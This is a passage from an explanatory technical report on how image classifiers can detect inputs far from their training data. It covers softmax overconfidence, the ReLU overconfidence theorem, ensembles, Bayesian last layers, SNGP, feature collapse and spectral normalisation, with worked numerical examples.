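# Distance-aware and uncertainty-aware classifiers: detecting inputs far from the training data

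## What a classifier does with an input unlike its training data

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photo. Most image classifiers are neural networks. An engineer supplies thousands of labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. The trained network usually works well on new inputs that resemble the training examples. When an input doesn't resemble them, the network still returns a label from its list, often with a high probability.

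Distance-aware classifiers are one way to handle inputs unlike the training data. They produce a score that rises as an input gets further from that data, so that a person or a slower system can take over when the score passes a threshold. Whether this works depends on how the network represents its inputs, the choice of threshold, and the kind of unfamiliar input.

### From photograph to confidence

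Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs receives a clear photo of a cat. Its input is a list of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers for a photo of 32 by 32 pixels. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. The vector that arrives just before the last step is the photo's *features*, and the space of all such vectors is *feature space*. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common type of network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes. The network's feature vectors have 512 entries. A single entry need not represent a recognizable trait such as whiskers, but training tends to gather photos of one class in one region of feature space, because that makes the last step easy.

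The last step is the output layer. It computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features:

$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $h(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights for class $k$. The *softmax* function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

If the cat photo gets a logit of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, the exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability, here 0.88, is its *confidence*. Another common summary is the *entropy* of the probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and largest when all classes are equally probable. With two classes, lower confidence always means higher entropy. Even with Gogulapati's ten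 classes, the two measures rank the test photos in almost the same order.

The softmax probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, so there is no share left for "neither". They also depend only on the differences between logits: add 100 to both scores and nothing changes. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, spell out the consequence. An ordinary output layer sets confidence by how far the features lie from the decision boundary, the surface where two classes tie, and the distance to the training data does not enter into it. A point can be a long way from the boundary and a long way from every training example too. (For one widely used kind of network there is even a proof that confidence can rise with distance from the data.)

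TensorFlow's tutorial *Uncertainty-aware Deep Learning with SNGP* trains a small network on 1,000 points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. It then tests the network on a third cluster of points, off to one side, that was not in the training data. The network confidently assigns these points to one of the two classes. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks makes the transition between the classes more gradual, but the averaged predictions still don't depend on distance from the training data.

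### Three photographs that call for different responses

Now give the cat-dog classifier three harder photos.

A cat-or-dog classifier may receive a photo so small and badly lit that people disagree about which animal it shows. The classifier should give each class a probability near 0.5. More training photos would not help, because the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the animal. This is called *aleatoric uncertainty*, uncertainty from noise or ambiguity in the data. It may account for some of the errors in Gogulapati's ten-class network. Of its 708 mistakes on 10,000 test photos, 133 were dogs labelled as cats or cats labelled as dogs, by far the most common mix-up.

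If a classifier trained on photos of cats and dogs is given a photo of an aeroplane, neither label is correct, and the training data contained nothing similar. The resulting uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could supply. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, as when a cat resembles a dog. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a workable test for epistemic uncertainty: it is high at a previously unseen input and falls once that input joins the training set, while aleatoric uncertainty does not change. The paper adds that aleatoric uncertainty is only meaningful for inputs like those in the training data. An aeroplane has no true proportion of cat to dog, but the softmax still outputs one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues,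 2025) uses the same example to point out that this output may strongly favour one label if the aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs.

The last photo is a cat in fog. The correct answer is still "cat", and the network may or may not find it.

Both the aeroplane and the foggy cat can count as *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs from a different source than the training data. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), what counts as a different source depends on the application, and most work in the field has gone into detecting new classes. Researchers call a change that brings in a new class a *semantic shift*, and a change that leaves the correct label alone a *covariate shift*. The fog is a kind of covariate shift called a *corruption*. The aeroplane is *far* OOD, while a fox would be *near* OOD because it looks much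 like the animals the network learned from. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) give more examples using an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. A meerkat is near OOD, a house number is far OOD, and an ape of a breed missing from the training photos is a covariate shift, because "ape" is still the right label.

*Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) describes a sensible target for the system, which is to accept correct predictions even when the input has shifted, and to reject wrong predictions and every prediction on a new class. By this standard, the aeroplane should never get a label, and the foggy cat should get one if the network predicts "cat". The animal on the sofa is a judgment call that depends on how serious a mistake would be, since even a perfect classifier would be wrong about half the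 time on photos like it.

The two kinds of uncertainty are less distinct than these examples suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and what it takes as input. A sharper camera would show what the animal on the sofa is, so the ambiguity is irreducible only for a classifier that has to work from those pixels.

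### Two warning signals

An *uncertainty-aware* classifier has a warning signal that answers the question "is the model unsure which class?" The signal can be low confidence, high entropy, or disagreement among several networks that saw the same training data. A *distance-aware* classifier has a signal that answers "is this input far from what it has seen?" (Li, Lu and colleagues argue that neither is the question one actually wants answered, an objection that belongs with the tests on unfamiliar classes.)

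Liu and colleagues define distance awareness formally. A classifier has it if some measure of uncertainty $u(x)$, computed from its predictions, satisfies

$$u(x) = v\big(d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})\big)$$

where $d(x, \mathcal{X}_{\text{IND}})$ is the average distance from $x$ to the training inputs and $v$ is a monotonic function. The distance has to reflect differences that matter. For sentences that means a difference in meaning and not in spelling. For photos, raw pixel distance is a poor choice, because moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes most of the numbers. Practical methods therefore measure distance between features. Gogulapati's version is about as simple as they come: average the features of correctly classified photos in each class, then measure how far a new photo lies from the average for its predicted class. This only works if the network has not mapped aeroplanes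 and cats to nearly the same features in the first place, a failure known as *feature collapse*.

Mukhoti and colleagues added ambiguous digits, which could pass for more than one number, to the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, and used small pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. Softmax entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, but its values on clothing were arbitrary. The same picture could get a low, high or intermediate value from different networks with the same training data. They also measured how densely the training features are packed around an input, which is closely related to distance. This density score separated clothing from digits cleanly but did not distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones. Clothing and digits overlapped, however, in two older network designs without the residual connections and constraint on the weights that Mukhoti and colleagues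 used.

If the uncertainty signal comes from a single network's softmax, it roughly measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance signal roughly measures epistemic uncertainty. This distinction fails when the uncertainty signal is disagreement among networks, which also reflects a lack of knowledge. However, the networks disagree only about which known class applies, so if they all classify an aeroplane as a cat, there is no disagreement to detect.

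One can also merge the signals into a single set of probabilities. Liu and colleagues show what the ideal merger looks like when the classifier must guard against the worst case:

$$p(y \mid x) = P_{\text{in}}(x)\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - P_{\text{in}}(x)\big)\,\frac{1}{K}$$

The combined prediction weights the network's output by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$, the probability that $x$ lies in the region the training data cover, and gives the remaining weight to a uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. Suppose a two-class network assigns a photo of an aeroplane a probability of 0.98 for cat. If $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is 0.1, the combined probability of cat is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.55. The uniform distribution comes from the worst-case assumption that any label could be correct outside the region the training data cover. Liu and colleagues concede that this is too cautious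 when the unfamiliar input is related to a known class, such as a pickup truck shown to a network that has learned "truck".

Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), approximates this merger. Its output layer produces a variance along with the logits, and the variance grows as features move away from the training features. SNGP then divides the logits by a factor that grows with the variance, which moves the probabilities towards an even split.

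The drawback is that one number now covers two conditions. A merged confidence of 0.55 could belong to the animal on the sofa or to the aeroplane, so Mukhoti and colleagues keep two separate scores. The merged number may be enough if the only decision is whether to call a person, but it is not enough for choosing which new photos to label for the next round of training. Gillis and Trappenberg note that selecting by total entropy directs labelling effort to noisy inputs whose uncertainty more data cannot reduce.

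### Measuring whether a signal works

Two of the three measures that recur in this literature are versions of the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad inputs caught against the share of good inputs flagged by mistake, at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the signal ranks a random bad input above a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

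For **OOD AUROC**, the bad inputs are the OOD ones. Suppose three pet photos get distance scores of 1, 2 and 6, and two OOD aeroplane photos get 5 and 9. The aeroplane at 9 scores higher than all three pets, and the one at 5 scores higher than two. That is five of the six possible aeroplane and pet pairs, so the OOD AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

For **error AUROC**, the bad inputs are those the classifier gets wrong, and low confidence is the warning sign. Suppose it labels three pet photos correctly with confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two wrongly with 0.97 and 0.60. The error at 0.60 ranks as more suspicious than all three correct answers, but the error at 0.97 ranks as more suspicious than only the one at 0.99. The errors rank as more suspicious in four of the six pairs, so the error AUROC is 0.67. Plain accuracy would be a bad substitute because Gogulapati's network erred on about 7%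 of its test photos, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 93% of the time.

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose five predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and four of them are right, a gap of 0.1. Five more have a confidence of 0.6 and two are right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.15. Gogulapati's network had an ECE of 0.049 on ordinary test photos, using 15 bins. The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a low value does not make a classifier useful. For example, a program that answers "cat, 50%" for every photo has an ECE of zero on a test set of half cats and half dogs.

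Detecting inputs unlike the training data and predicting the classifier's own errors have been treated as separate problems since at least 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel evaluated softmax confidence on both in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The two are easy to confuse because the same score can be used for both, and both can be evaluated with AUROC. But an out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test labels each input by its source, regardless of the classifier's answer. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) observe in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that a method can do well at OOD detection without taking the classifier into account.

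*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes two cases in which the OOD test scores an alarm differently from how the person running the system would judge it. If foggy photos are the OOD set and the network correctly labels a foggy cat, an alarm counts as correct in the OOD test, but for the operator it is a false alarm that discards a good answer. If the network calls a dog in an ordinary photo a cat, an alarm counts as a mistake in the OOD test, though the operator wants it. Jaeger and colleagues also raise the problem of deciding how thick the fog must be before a photo counts as an outlier. People will disagree about that, whereas whether the network got the label right is a matter of fact.

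Error AUROC is hard to compare across classifiers because each one is scored on detecting its own mistakes. A change that makes a classifier less accurate can raise its error AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore insist on judging the signal together with the classifier's accuracy.

The tests also disagree in practice. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, trained two copies of the same network on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, one in the standard way and one with CutMix, a technique that pastes patches of training images into each other. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as foreign, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes. Gogulapati found a similar gap between signals on clean test photos, where confidence reached an error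 AUROC of 0.923 and feature distance only 0.822. These figures come from one training run with a very simple distance, and they don't show how either signal handles aeroplanes. They do suggest that an engineer mainly worried about mistakes on ordinary photos should start with the softmax.

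## Why confidence need not fall with distance

Low softmax confidence is a decent sign of a mistake on ordinary photos, but to detect inputs far from the training data, confidence would have to fall with distance. Ordinary training only rewards right answers on the training examples, so it doesn't directly constrain confidence on other inputs. In one large family of networks, confidence provably rises towards 1 along almost any straight line out from the origin.

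### Networks made of straight pieces

The family uses the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\max(0,t)$, as its nonlinear function. It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit in the network is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed numbers, and any chain of such steps amounts to a single one:

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

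Here $f(x)$ is the list of logits, $V$ has one row per class, and $a$ is a fixed vector. When a unit switches, $V$ and $a$ change, and the network becomes a different linear function of the input.

A network with one input and two hidden units can compute ReLU$(x)$ − 3·ReLU$(x-1)$. Below 0 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is on, and the output is $x$. Above 1 both are on, and the output is $3-2x$. Neither unit switches again, so the output keeps falling with a slope of −2 as $x$ grows, regardless of where the training data end.

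In a network with 3,072 inputs and thousands of units, the pieces are regions of a 3,072-dimensional space. Each region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. There are finitely many, and some extend to infinity. Convolutional layers, residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling keep a network in this family. So does batch normalisation, which after training only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers.

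### The overconfidence theorem

Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ and follow the softmax probabilities. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

The theorem requires only that no region have a matrix $V$ with two identical rows. If two rows were identical, the gap between those two classes' logits would stay constant throughout the region instead of growing with distance. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network, but they also know of no way to enforce them during training, which would have been one way to prevent high confidence far from the data.

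The proof follows $\alpha x$ along the ray from the origin through $x$ as $\alpha$ grows. The ray can't re-enter a region it has left, because each region is convex, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. In that region the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the class's row of $V$. Each logit is a straight line in $\alpha$, so the gap between the steepest line and each of the others grows at a constant rate. Softmax exponentiates these gaps, so the probabilities of all the other classes approach zero. The words "almost any" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

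Suppose the input $x$ is one-dimensional and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by $2x$ for every positive $x$. The confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x=1$, 0.998 at $x=3$, and about two billionths below 1 at $x=10$. If all the training examples lay between −3 and 3, the input at 10 would be far from all of them but still get the highest confidence of the three.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. Here it only moves the overconfidence farther out. With a temperature of 5, the confidence is 0.88 at $x=5$ but practically 1 again by $x=50$.

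Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved a similar result for scaling only one entry of the input, under slightly stronger conditions on the matrix $V$ of the final region. This matters for tables of numbers such as medical records, where a blood test entered in the wrong unit can be a thousand times too large while every other value looks normal.

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which do become uncertain far from the training data. An RBF network's logits are weighted sums of bumps $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$, one centred on each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, the bumps and therefore the logits approach zero, so the classes become almost equally probable. Hein and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance required. With two classes, $\gamma = 1$ and weights that differ by 10 in total between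 the classes, the confidence is within 0.01 of 0.5 at any point more than about 2.5 from the nearest training example. Both kinds of network use the same softmax, so the overconfidence of ReLU networks comes from how their logits behave far from the data.

### How much of this carries over to photographs

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. To test how much of the effect remains, they scaled each of 10,000 random noise images until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the allowed range. When the researchers forced them back into it, the CIFAR-10 network still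 had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of them.

A camera is unlikely to produce those images, though. On more natural foreign images, the same kind of network loses some confidence, as the middle column below shows. The right-hand column shows the results of a remedy that Hein and colleagues propose. Half of each training batch is noise, and the network learns to give low confidence on it, even after small changes to the noise chosen to raise that confidence.

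| Images shown to a CIFAR-10 network | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photos | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 |

With ten classes, a neutral prediction has a confidence of 0.1. The ordinary network's confidence is far above that on every row. Noise training works very well on noise and surprisingly well on house numbers, but it doesn't help on CIFAR-100 or classrooms, which look more like the training photos. The theorem still holds after noise training, and a scaling factor of about 45 brings the CIFAR-10 network back to 99.9% confidence.

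A low average confidence can also hide individual failures. A digit classifier had a mean confidence of 49% on greyscale photos of animals and vehicles, but the supplement to Hein and colleagues' paper shows one photo that the network labelled "2" with 99.6% confidence.

The main evidence that confidence does tend to fall with distance comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. Across eight datasets of images and text, they found that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without seeing the input, which for a classifier is the share of each class in the training set. They argue that a trained network's weights respond strongly to a limited set of patterns. An unfamiliar input contains less of those patterns, so its signal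 shrinks from layer to layer until the network's fixed offsets determine the output.

This is compatible with the theorem. Hein and colleagues make the input larger without limit, while the inputs that Kang and colleagues study, such as rotated digits or sketches of familiar objects, stay in the normal range but lose the familiar patterns. Kang and colleagues' result is a good reason to try plain confidence before building anything else, though it has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to fool the network. The constant prediction also has higher confidence when the training set is less balanced. If 95% of the scans in a screening dataset are healthy, a network that falls back on the constant will give a meaningless scan a 0.95 probability of being healthy.

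The theorem does not cover many recent networks, because they replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as the GELU or contain layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's numbers separately for each input. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$ on a short interval. Outside that interval, the outputs of 14 of them kept growing roughly linearly in both directions, much as a ReLU network's would. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with the drift to a constant by limiting their claim of divergence to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no normalisation, since a softmax output cannot exceed 1. That bound offers little reassurance about classifiers, because the concern is that their probabilities approach 1 far from the training data.

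Layer normalisation makes more of a difference. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that when an infinitely wide network is trained to convergence on a squared-error loss, a single layer-normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within fixed limits on every input. But an output within fixed limits can still be confident. If the gap between two logits levels off at 10, the confidence levels off at 0.99995.

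### What the output layer measures

Suppose the features were ideal, so that photos unlike the training data always landed far from it in feature space. An ordinary, or *dense*, output layer would still not turn that distance into doubt, because it responds only to distance from the decision boundary. With two classes, the boundary is the flat surface where the gap between the logits is zero. The gap is

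$$g(x) = (w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}) \cdot h(x) + (b_{\text{cat}} - b_{\text{dog}})$$

By ordinary geometry, the distance from a feature vector to the boundary is $|g(x)|$ divided by the length of $w_{\text{cat}} - w_{\text{dog}}$.

Suppose the weight vector has length 2 and the training photos lie between 1 and 3 units from the boundary, so their confidence ranges from 0.88 to 0.998. A foreign photo 1 unit from the boundary but 50 units to the side of the training photos gets 0.88, the same as a training photo 1 unit from the boundary. Another foreign photo, 50 units from the boundary, gets almost exactly 1. A detector that flags low confidence would treat the first photo as ordinary and the second as exceptionally safe.

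### Averaging several networks

An ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged, can be less confident far from the training data because its members sometimes disagree there. But Liu and colleagues point out that if all the members make confident predictions far from the data, the ensemble will too.

Ulmer and Cinà study an ensemble of ReLU networks as one entry of the input is scaled without limit, assuming that $V$ has no zero entries in each network's last region. Each member's probabilities settle at fixed values, usually with all the probability on one class, so anything computed from them settles as well. They prove this for confidence, for the entropy of the averaged prediction, and for two measures of disagreement: the variance between members and the *mutual information*, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy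 of the members' own predictions. The same analysis covers Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network several times with randomly chosen units off.

If ten networks classify an input far outside the training data and all settle on "cat", their averaged confidence is 1 and their disagreement is zero. If seven settle on "cat" and three on "dog", the averaged confidence is 0.7 and stays there however much further the input moves. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect inputs far from the training data, which is a little stronger than what they prove. Their theorem shows that the scores stop responding to distance, but an uncertainty score can still settle at a high value. A seven-to-three split has an entropy of 0.61 against a maximum of 0.69, high enough for most detectors to flag the input. Whether the score settles high or low depends on how the networks happen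 to extrapolate beyond the data.

Their experiments with two crescents of points fit this. Ordinary ensembles and dropout produced wide, open-ended areas of constant certainty. These areas were less apparent in an *anchored* ensemble, whose training encourages the members to differ, so diversity helps but does not guarantee that confidence falls with distance.

### A distribution over the last layer's weights

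Training normally produces a single value for each weight. A Bayesian method keeps a probability distribution over the weight values that are plausible given the data, and averages the predictions over it. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) analyses a version that takes little compute, because it leaves the trained network unchanged and puts a Gaussian distribution over the output layer's weights only. The Gaussian usually comes from the Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and makes it wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the training loss.

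For two classes, the logit gap then has a mean $m(x) = \mu \cdot h(x)$ and a variance $v(x) = h(x)^\top \Sigma\, h(x)$, where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the weights. A standard approximation gives the probability of "cat" as the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ of

$$z(x) = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{\pi}{8}\, v(x)}}$$

The variance shrinks $z$ and never changes its sign, so the predicted class stays the same. Now scale the input. In the last region the features grow in a straight line, $h(\alpha x) = \alpha u + c$ for some fixed vectors $u$ and $c$. The mean therefore grows like $\alpha\, \mu \cdot u$ and the variance like $\alpha^2\, u^\top \Sigma u$. The square root of the variance grows at the same rate as the mean, $\alpha$ cancels, and $z$ settles:

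$$z(\alpha x) \;\to\; \frac{\mu \cdot u}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\, u^\top \Sigma u}}$$

Confidence levels off below 1, at a value that depends on the width of the Gaussian and that the derivation does not require to be 0.5. In a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig acknowledge that such networks can still be overconfident. They address this by adding a random function whose variance grows with the cube of $\alpha$, so that the denominator outgrows the numerator and $z$ goes to zero.

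In the one-dimensional example, the logit gap still has a mean of $2x$, and its variance is zero in the second column, $x^2$ in the third and $x^2 + x^3/10$ in the last.

| $x$ | Single set of weights | Gaussian over weights | With cubic variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

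Quadrupling the Gaussian's variance lowers the far-away confidence from 0.96 to 0.83, but it also lowers the confidence at $x=1$, among the training data, from 0.84 to 0.78. The cubic term mostly avoids this second effect because it is tiny near the origin. It depends on distance from the origin, which is a reasonable proxy for distance from the data only after the engineer has centred the data there and scaled it.

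In experiments the last-layer method did well on extreme inputs, with one exception. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied noise images by 2,000. A ten-class CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 98.7% on these images, and the Gaussian lowered it to 17.4%. For an MNIST network, confidence only fell from 100% to 99.9%. Their theorem covers two classes, so the MNIST result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that confidence can stay below 1 and still be very high. The setting was also favourable, since they had chosen the width of the Gaussian using unscaled noise images. On ordinary images from other datasets the gain was small. The CIFAR-10 network's OOD AUROC on house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964.

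### Why the safest prediction is an even split

So far, this report has assumed that confidence should fall far from the data. Liu and colleagues argue for this by treating prediction as a game in which nature, the opponent, chooses the true labels. Inside the training domain, nature must follow the pattern in the training data. Outside it, nature can choose any labels, because the model has no information about them. The best prediction in this game is the one whose worst possible result is least bad.

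Liu and colleagues compare predictions using a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a penalty that only the true probabilities minimise on average. Calibration error is unsuitable because a classifier that ignores its input can still score perfectly on it. The Brier score is one strictly proper rule. It is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. Suppose a cat-or-dog classifier gives an aeroplane photo a probability of 0.98 for cat. If the photo's label is "cat", the penalty is 0.0008. If the label is "dog", the penalty is $0.98^2 + 0.98^2$, or 1.92. An even split has a penalty of 0.5 either way. Any move away from the even split lowers one of the two penalties and raises the other, so the even split has the smallest worst-case penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities also minimise the worst-case penalty for any number of classes and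 for a wide family of scoring rules that includes the logarithmic one.

The best policy is therefore the merged prediction from the previous section, which uses the trained model's answer inside the domain and gives every class equal probability outside it. Following this policy requires telling whether an input is inside the domain, and the input's distance from the training data can be used to do that. Liu and colleagues call distance awareness, as they define it, a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates.

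### Where the argument is open to doubt

The mathematics of the game is sound, but the step from the game to the definition is informal. The optimal policy requires the probability that an input belongs to the training domain. Distance is a natural way to estimate that probability, but Liu and colleagues do not prove that it is the only way. A network that has learned low confidence on noise images follows part of the same policy without measuring distance.

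The definition awkwardly uses the average distance to all training inputs. Suppose half of the training data is at −10 on a line and half is at +10. A point at 0, in the middle of the empty gap, has an average distance of 10 from the data, and so does a point at +10, where half of the data lies. A score that followed the definition exactly would be the same at both points. The Gaussian process that Liu and colleagues treat as the model case does distinguish them, because its variance depends mostly on the nearest training points. Liu and colleagues evidently want distance to nearby data, and practical methods measure something closer to that.

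The game also assumes that the label is always the worst one for the classifier, and that the classes are so different that a wrong answer is a disaster. Liu and colleagues give the example of a cancer classifier, where the true answer is a type of cancer that needs completely different treatment. In that setting, the classifier should split its probability evenly and a doctor should be consulted. The foggy cat from earlier is different because its label follows the same rule as the training labels, so a classifier that drops to 50% whenever it sees fog throws away correct answers. Whether to plan for the worst case depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the effort of asking a person.

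Rocha and colleagues make a related objection, that a model can sometimes know the answer for an input far from its training data. They built a task in which the answers follow an exact wave pattern that depends only on the distance from a centre. A model that recovered the formula from the training data could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries. On those same queries, ensembles of networks were confidently wrong, and distance-based scores ranked these queries as the most uncertain. The example suits their thesis, and data such as cat photos don't follow a formula anyone can recover. For data that do follow a law, such as physical measurements, a distance signal will flag many questions that a better model could answer.

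The hardest part is the metric, the rule for measuring distance between two inputs. The argument requires a metric that places an aeroplane far from every cat but keeps a cat in an unusual pose near other cats. Such a metric for photos would already solve much of the detection problem, with or without a neural network. The usual substitute is distance between a network's own features. But a classifier gets its accuracy by discarding differences that don't help to separate its classes, and these may include the differences between an aeroplane and a cat.

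## Keeping distances intact inside the network

A network's layers shrink and stretch the distances between inputs, which determines how much of the difference between an aeroplane and a cat remains in the features. An engineer can constrain this shrinking and stretching during training.

### Feature collapse

Take a toy problem whose inputs are points in a plane. Every cat in the training data lies near $(-1, 0)$ and every dog near $(1, 0)$. The second coordinate is close to 0 in every example, so it carries no information about the class, and a network loses nothing by dropping it:

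$$h(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, 0)$$

This map sends $(0, 100)$ to $(0, 0)$, so two inputs 100 units apart get the same features. It also sends $(-1, 100)$ to $(-1, 0)$, right among the cats. A better output layer can't fix this, because it gives the same output for any two inputs with the same features. Collapse can also be partial. If the network shrinks the second coordinate by a factor of 1,000, the point $(-1, 100)$ lands 0.1 from the middle of the cats, which may be well within their ordinary spread.

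Postels and colleagues attribute feature collapse to the fact that classifiers can do better on the training data by relying on a few cues that correlate with the label and discarding the rest. Steger, Knoll and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024). A network that only has to tell 0 from 1 can look only for a straight line. A 7 also contains a straight line, so the network may give it the features of a 1. They expect CutMix to help, because pasting half of a 0 onto half of a 1 makes an image that looks a bit like a 7, so detecting a straight line is no longer enough.

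Some of this discarding is useful. A good cat detector should ignore where in the frame the cat sits. The network should therefore discard the cat's position but keep the difference between a cat and an aeroplane. The labels "cat" and "dog" don't specify which of these to keep.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

Liu and colleagues ask the features to satisfy a two-sided limit, the *bi-Lipschitz condition*, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$:

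$$L_1\, d(x, x') \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2\, d(x, x')$$

Here $d$ is the distance between inputs, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are fixed numbers with $0 < L_1 < L_2$. The left inequality prevents feature collapse. The toy map violates it for any positive $L_1$, since $(0,100)$ and $(0,0)$ are 100 apart as inputs and 0 apart as features. The right inequality prevents small input changes from causing large feature changes. A map that multiplied the first coordinate by 1,000 would turn noise of size 0.01 into a shift of 10, so a slightly noisy cat would look like a foreign input.

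The condition allows a good deal of distortion. Suppose $L_1$ is 0.28 and $L_2$ is 3.1. An input 1 unit from a training example can land up to 3.1 units away in feature space, and an input 10 units away can land as near as 2.8. The condition guarantees that the second input lands further away in feature space only if it is more than about 11 times as far from the training example as the first. This factor is the ratio of $L_2$ to $L_1$, and multiplying every feature by 10 would change both constants but not their ratio. A useful distance signal needs a small ratio, which is a stronger requirement than $L_1$ being above zero.

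### Spectral normalisation

A layer's offsets don't change distances, and the ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so any stretching comes from the weight matrix $W$. The largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector is its *largest singular value*, also called its spectral norm. Spectral normalisation keeps this number below a chosen cap during training.

Take the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

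The matrix $W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$ turns $(1, 1)$, which has length 1.41, into $(3, 9)$, which has length 9.49, so it lengthens that vector by a factor of 6.71. It turns $(1, -1)$ into $(3, -1)$, a factor of 2.24. These are the largest and smallest factors by which $W$ lengthens any vector, and they are the square roots of 45 and 5, the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$.

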